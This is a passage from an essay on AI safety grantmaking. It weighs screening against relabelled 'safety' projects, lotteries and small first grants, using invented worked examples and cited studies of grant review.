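A funder that pays after results still needs someone to decide whether the finished work was safety work. That is easier than judging a proposal, because a referee can run the test. But paying after results creates a new way to relabel work, since a company can add a new introduction to research it has already finished for commercial reasons and claim the prize. The funder would then be paying for work that already existed. It would help to accept only work begun after the announcement and to ask entrants for dated records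 of when they started.

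## When does screening cost more than it saves?

Every check that stops relabelled projects also turns away some sincere ones and takes staff time that the funder could have spent looking for good work. Whether a check is worth having depends heavily on how many applicants are opportunistic.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a fund whose screen stops 80 per cent of opportunistic applicants and wrongly refuses 10 per cent of sincere ones. These rates are invented.

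| Opportunistic share of applicants | Opportunistic applicants stopped | Opportunistic applicants passed | Sincere applicants wrongly refused | Sincere applicants passed | Opportunistic share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 4 | 98 | 882 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 50 | 450 | 18% |

The same screen lets through a much higher share of opportunists in a boom. If new money raises their share of applicants from 10 to 50 per cent, the screen would have to stop nearly 98 per cent of them to keep their share of those who pass at 2.4 per cent. A funder who trusts a screen because it worked well in quiet years may fund more opportunists than expected.

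The screen is also most useful in a boom, when more applicants are likely to be opportunistic. If half of them are, it wrongly refuses one sincere applicant for every eight opportunists it stops, but if only 10 per cent are, it refuses more sincere applicants than opportunists, even though nearly all the applicants who pass are sincere.

The harm from those refusals depends on how much money the fund has. If it can afford only 100 grants and picks at random from those who pass, other sincere applicants take the places of the ones it refused. If 10 per cent of applicants are opportunists, about 2 of the 100 grants go to them, compared with 10 without screening. But if the fund can pay for everyone, each wrongful refusal may prevent a sincere project. Screening is then worthwhile only if funding an opportunist does at least 90/80, or about 1.1, times as much harm as funding a sincere applicant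 does good.

AI safety may be moving towards that second situation. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* predicts that money from Anthropic and OpenAI will arrive while good opportunities remain scarce. Manifund had an incentive to make this prediction, because it was raising funds for a programme meant to find such opportunities.

### Missed successes and active harm

A screen may refuse the best sincere projects more often than the rest, which would do more harm than refusing sincere projects at random. In the comments on Linch's list of refused applications, Austin Chen of Manifund compared university admissions with investing in very young companies. A university needs a high average, because its students affect one another and its prestige depends on them. An investor can tolerate 99 failures and mainly needs to avoid missing the one company that grows a thousandfold. Chen thought grants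 for the long-term future were more like the investments, though he acknowledged that their results are harder to measure and that having few bad grants might help a funder raise money.

Jeff Kaufman replied that an investor can lose only the money they invest, whereas a bad grant can do harm. For example, a funder might pay for outreach by someone combative and unconvincing, or support someone with poor judgement about which dangerous information to share.

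Chen accepted that this was a real consideration but doubted that it should count for much. He said it depended on how large and how common the successes and harms were, and illustrated this with two invented sets of 100 projects. In the hopeful set, one project is worth +1,000 and four are worth −100 each. In the dangerous set, two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each. The other 95 projects in each set are worth about nothing.

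Suppose a screen stops 80 per cent of the harmful projects in either set. The table gives the average total value for two versions of this screen, one that also rejects half of the successful projects and one that rejects a tenth of them.

| Set | No screen | Screen that refuses half the successes | Screen that refuses a tenth of the successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | +600 | +420 | +820 |
| Dangerous | −1,000 | +400 | +1,200 |

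In the hopeful set, the screen prevents 320 units of harm, so it is worth using only if it rejects fewer than 32 per cent of the successes. In the dangerous set, rejecting every applicant would be better than funding them all. Chen and Kaufman therefore disagree about how bad the worst grants are and how often a careful funder rejects the best ones.

Chen's intuition was that the best projects are much better than the worst are bad, and that the best often don't look good at the start. His example was Manifold, a prediction-market company he had helped to build, which looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied to a grants programme and had been refused elsewhere. This example doesn't show how many projects that looked equally sketchy went on to fail.

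Manifund has since offered a more impressive example, the $143,000 that four of its regrantors gave in August 2023 to the team that became Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside AI models during training. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won $160m from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that if the grants had been shares, they would now be worth $7.6m, more than the $5.2m it had spent on all its regranting. This treats another funder's decision as a measure of success, which it may not be, and Manifund picked the example for a fundraising appeal.

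If we accept the example, it supports only half of Chen's argument. A few grants may produce most of the value, but this one didn't look bad at the start. Richardson writes in *What makes a good "regrant"?* that the main regrantor had mentored the team's leader and that the team had published a detailed six-month plan, so a sensible screen would probably have passed it.

Relabelled projects fit awkwardly into this debate because most would be worthless rather than harmful. The chatbot company's tests would be among the 95 projects worth about nothing, but such projects still use up money. If a cheap check removed 40 of them from the hopeful set and nothing else, the remaining 60 projects would still be worth +600, or 10 each on average instead of 6. The funder could then spend the savings on more projects like those 60, if it could find any.

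A funder who believes that faster AI progress makes a catastrophe more likely could see relabelled capabilities research as actively harmful. Richardson raised that worry about a $200,000 Manifund grant to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, for a pilot of a new benchmark. Developers need good tests to train their models on, so a benchmark can speed up progress. Richardson expressed low confidence in this opinion and didn't suggest that Epoch had misdescribed anything. Manifund had little information about the project because the details were confidential.

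### Delay, staff time and polish

Linch would not have learned that the worries about one applicant were a false alarm if another funder hadn't paid for the project. Linch called the case a good example of how too much caution can do more harm than good. A funder normally doesn't find out whether its worries were justified, because refused projects often don't happen. It can review its bad grants but has no results from the good projects it turned away, so its experience will tend to make it stricter.

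Checks also take time. Chen noted that a funder who consults several others has to wait for the slowest to reply, who may be ill or on holiday. He suggested that the funder could announce it will approve the grant in 48 hours unless someone objects, which limits the wait but treats silence as approval. The leader of the Timaeus team told Richardson that Manifund's early money let them start months sooner.

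Staff time probably matters more to a large funder. If a check takes three hours per application, 1,000 applications need 3,000 hours. If the check stops 80 per cent of opportunists, that is about 38 hours for each one stopped when opportunists make up 10 per cent of applicants, and 7.5 hours when they make up half. Hazell says the field is already leaving good grants unmade for lack of grantmakers. Time spent on a weak check may therefore leave another good grant unmade, so a funder should keep slow checks for large grants and for applications that have already raised a specific doubt.

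Formal criteria, such as the rubrics described earlier, have a less obvious drawback. Müller (2026), drawing on almost four decades of applying for and judging European research grants, argues in *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* that as criteria become more detailed, applicants get better at satisfying them, and funders end up rewarding skill at writing proposals. Strict conflict-of-interest rules make this worse in specialised fields because they exclude the experts who know the applicants. The remaining reviewers know less about the subject and rely more on whether the proposal is complete and matches the wording of the call.

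Some consultancies advertise a 65 per cent success rate for one European programme, roughly three times the average. This is a marketing claim, and consultancies can choose promising clients. Müller's essay rests on personal experience and contains no data of its own. The Novo Nordisk study of promotional language is stronger evidence that wording is associated with funding, though it didn't test formal criteria.

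Better evidence exists on whether reviewers' scores predict results, and Haining Wang (2026) summarises much of it in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*. Among 6,873 American heart, lung and blood research grants, reviewers' rankings were barely better than chance at predicting which would produce a very highly cited paper. Australian researchers estimated that 59 per cent of 620 funded projects would sometimes have missed out on funding if different reviewers had scored them. A review of 105 studies concluded that reviewers' judgements predict how a project later performs only weakly at best, and that the best-documented effect of grant review is a bias against innovative work.

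Most of these studies compare only funded projects, so they can't show whether reviewers are good at rejecting hopeless proposals. These results are a reason to distrust small differences in score near the cut-off, but not to stop reviewing. They also concern scientific quality, and it is probably easier to recognise that a customer-service test has nothing to do with deception than to predict citations.

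### Who decides what counts as safety?

Screening can also turn a disagreement about AI safety into an accusation. A researcher might believe that misaligned weapons or medical systems could kill many people, but find the arguments about human extinction flimsy. If she studies failures in today's systems and calls this AI safety, she is using the term in an ordinary way. A funder concerned with extinction may have good reason to reject her application, but not to call her work safetywashing. Such accusations could make the word the "bludgeon" that its critics feared.

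*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) measured what falls outside a prevailing definition of safety. It covered 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. A language model classified each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, based on its title and abstract. A related model then rechecked the safety and ethics papers, removed those that treated the subject as a side note, and recorded the remaining papers' methods and whose harm they mentioned. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

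Safety papers grew from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Of the 254 safety and ethics papers that focused on race, only three used safety vocabulary to describe racial harm.

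Part of this result follows from how Silva and Oduro defined safety, as they acknowledge. They counted research on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk as safety, and generally classed work on social bias in language models as ethics. They chose this definition because most AI companies' safety frameworks draw the line in roughly the same place. The vocabulary test depends less on the definition, because the model recorded each paper's words for racial harm separately from its category. But the test measures how researchers describe their work, not what funders refuse.

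The study is also limited because its models read only abstracts, and because one of the two researchers settled the disagreements between those models and a second model used to check them. The second model agreed with them fairly well about which papers mentioned harm to people, but less well about which were central enough to keep.

Some research relevant to AI safety is published as ethics. For example, papers on filters for toxic language and on alignment training found that these measures harmed some users, especially speakers of African American English. A funder who pays for such filters should want to know that they fail for some users, whatever the field calls the problem. Rejecting this work because of its label would repeat the relabeller's mistake of judging a project by its vocabulary.

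But the same study also gives a reason for a narrow definition. Only 28 of its 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests or biological risk. A funder worried about catastrophe could reasonably conclude that these subjects need protected money, and that a wider definition would make them even easier to overlook. The figure understates the total work on them, because the study counted each paper under one main subject and excluded preprints, workshops and company reports. It still suggests that safety researchers mostly publish on other things.

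A narrow definition is also easier to enforce. If "safety" covers anything that makes an AI system better for somebody, the chatbot company qualifies without stretching the term. Silva and Oduro themselves put general reliability gains in a separate category so that funders don't count them as safety. They disagree with funders concerned about catastrophe over whose harm matters, but both sides could reject a routine product test.

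I think a narrow scope does little harm to honest applicants who can read the limits before applying. It does much more harm when the funder calls for "AI safety" projects in general and then suspects applicants who took those words at face value. When a project falls outside the fund's scope, the funder should give only that as the reason for refusing it.

### Drawing lots among good applications

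When reviewers can't reliably tell good proposals apart, a funder can use a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject the proposals below a quality threshold and the funder draws lots among the rest. The British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand have all used some version of this.

A lottery saves the time reviewers spend ranking proposals, and polishing a proposal beyond the threshold doesn't improve its chances. But a lottery doesn't detect relabelling. If the fund in the earlier example draws 100 winners from the 830 applicants who passed, a relabelled project that barely passed has the same 12 per cent chance as the best proposal. The threshold therefore has to include the checks that catch relabelling, such as asking whether customers would pay for the work anyway.

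If an uncertain funder draws lots among everyone who passes, a weaker proposal can win while a clearly stronger one loses, as *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out. The Swiss National Science Foundation limits this problem by using lots only to break ties.

The limited evidence on results mostly suggests that choosing projects by lottery does no harm. From 2013 to 2021 the Volkswagen Foundation had a jury choose some projects and picked others by lottery from proposals that had passed expert review. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* (Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues, 2026) reports no difference between the two groups in publications or patent applications. Those are crude measures, and they might not show it if the jury chose better work.

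New Zealand's lottery allowed a randomised trial of whether winning a grant helped researchers. The trial followed 88 winners and losers of the draw for an average of 3.8 years. HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, reports that winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers, with a plausible range from 0.67 to 1.39, and had 1.06 times as many citations. The trial was too small to establish whether the money helped, and it didn't compare the lottery with choosing by score.

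Lotteries also change who applies. The British Academy introduced one in 2022 for its £10,000 research grants. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (British Academy, 2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100. About 60 per cent passed the threshold, and the share of awards going to Asian and Black researchers grew. The academy's chief executive told Times Higher Education that people who had ruled themselves out were now applying. AI safety funders want newcomers too, but a lottery that encourages hesitant researchers may also encourage opportunists, and the British figures don't separate the two groups.

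A funder can go further and draw lots before anyone writes a full proposal. A German foundation that supports new ideas in university teaching did this in 2024. It received 6,033 short expressions of interest, drew 500 from the eligible ones, then reviewed 461 full proposals and funded 152. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this process cost €4.2m in working time, 68 per cent less than the roughly €13.1m it would have cost to review full proposals from everyone willing to write one. The larger figure comes from a simulation based partly on applicants' predictions of whether they would have written a full proposal.

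A lottery at the start would leave an AI safety fund with the same share of opportunists, because it removes applicants at random. But staff could then check a few hundred proposals properly. Spending three hours on each of 500 proposals would take 1,500 hours, compared with about 17,400 hours for all 5,792 eligible applications in the German round. The funder would, however, lose over 90 per cent of the best ideas before anyone had looked at them. Applicants were split, with 49.6 per cent preferring the lottery and 47.8 per cent preferring ordinary review.

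Wang's own study suggests that a lottery can do much worse than reviewers' scores. It compared ways of filling a few extra places from 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. The papers with the highest average scores went on to earn more citations than papers drawn at random, so the scores were informative even among rejected papers. However, Wang's lottery drew from all the rejected papers, while most funders draw only from applications above a threshold, where the differences should be smaller.

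The same study suggests a risk in letting one enthusiast overrule a panel. Wang ranked the papers by how far one reviewer's score stood above the others, after adjusting for the average. When used to fill extra places equal to a tenth of the year's accepted papers, this ranking did about as well as a lottery, and 7.75 percentile points worse on citations than ranking by average score. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process also lets one keen recommender get a project funded, but the study is only weak evidence against it, because citations to conference papers are a poor measure of reduced risk and recommenders discuss their differences at length. The result still undercuts the idea that a lone supporter usually knows something the others have missed.

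### Small first grants

A funder can also give an applicant it doubts a small grant and see what they do with it. Manifund's regrantors mostly work this way. In the programme's 2025 cycle they made 146 grants worth about $2m in total. Ten grants of $50,000 or more accounted for about 42 per cent of the money, and the other 136 averaged roughly $8,500. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced a similar $1m round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000.

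Suppose a funder has 40 applicants who each want $100,000. Half are opportunists, but the funder can't tell which. Funding everyone in full would send $2m to opportunists. The funder could instead give each applicant $10,000, have a referee examine the results, and offer the other $90,000 only to those who pass. If the referee stops 80 per cent of the opportunists, as in the earlier screen, four get the full amount and sixteen keep their first payment, so opportunists receive $560,000 in total.

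An equally accurate check of the written proposals would have wasted only $400,000, because the sixteen opportunists it caught would have received nothing. The first grant is worth paying for only if finished work is easier to judge than a proposal. If the referee could stop 95 per cent of opportunists by examining results, the waste would fall to $290,000. That accuracy seems realistic for a benchmark, which the referee can run, but much less so for a theory project that needs years to produce anything.

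The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme gives some idea of what to expect from small grants awarded by lottery. Reviewers check anonymous proposals, a jury decides which deserve funding, and the fund draws lots among them for grants of €50,000 to €175,000. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that about a quarter of the winners said their projects had missed their original aims, though some of those projects still produced new methods or collaborations. Citation results varied more widely than in the fund's ordinary programme, as expected from riskier research.

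Vingre's consultancy evaluated the programme for the fund, and the comparison wasn't randomised. Still, it shows that whether a project met its aims is a poor test of sincerity, because an honest researcher's experiment may fail, while the chatbot company can always deliver its tests. Before offering more money, a funder should ask whether the first grant was spent on the problem in the proposal, and accept a clear account of why something didn't work.

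Few funders will investigate a $10,000 application, so an opportunist can collect several such grants. The sums are low enough that a funder may sensibly tolerate some of this. The losses grow when the next funder takes the first small grant as proof that somebody has checked the applicant. Labelling these grants "small bet, not checked" on Manifund's public list would help to prevent that.
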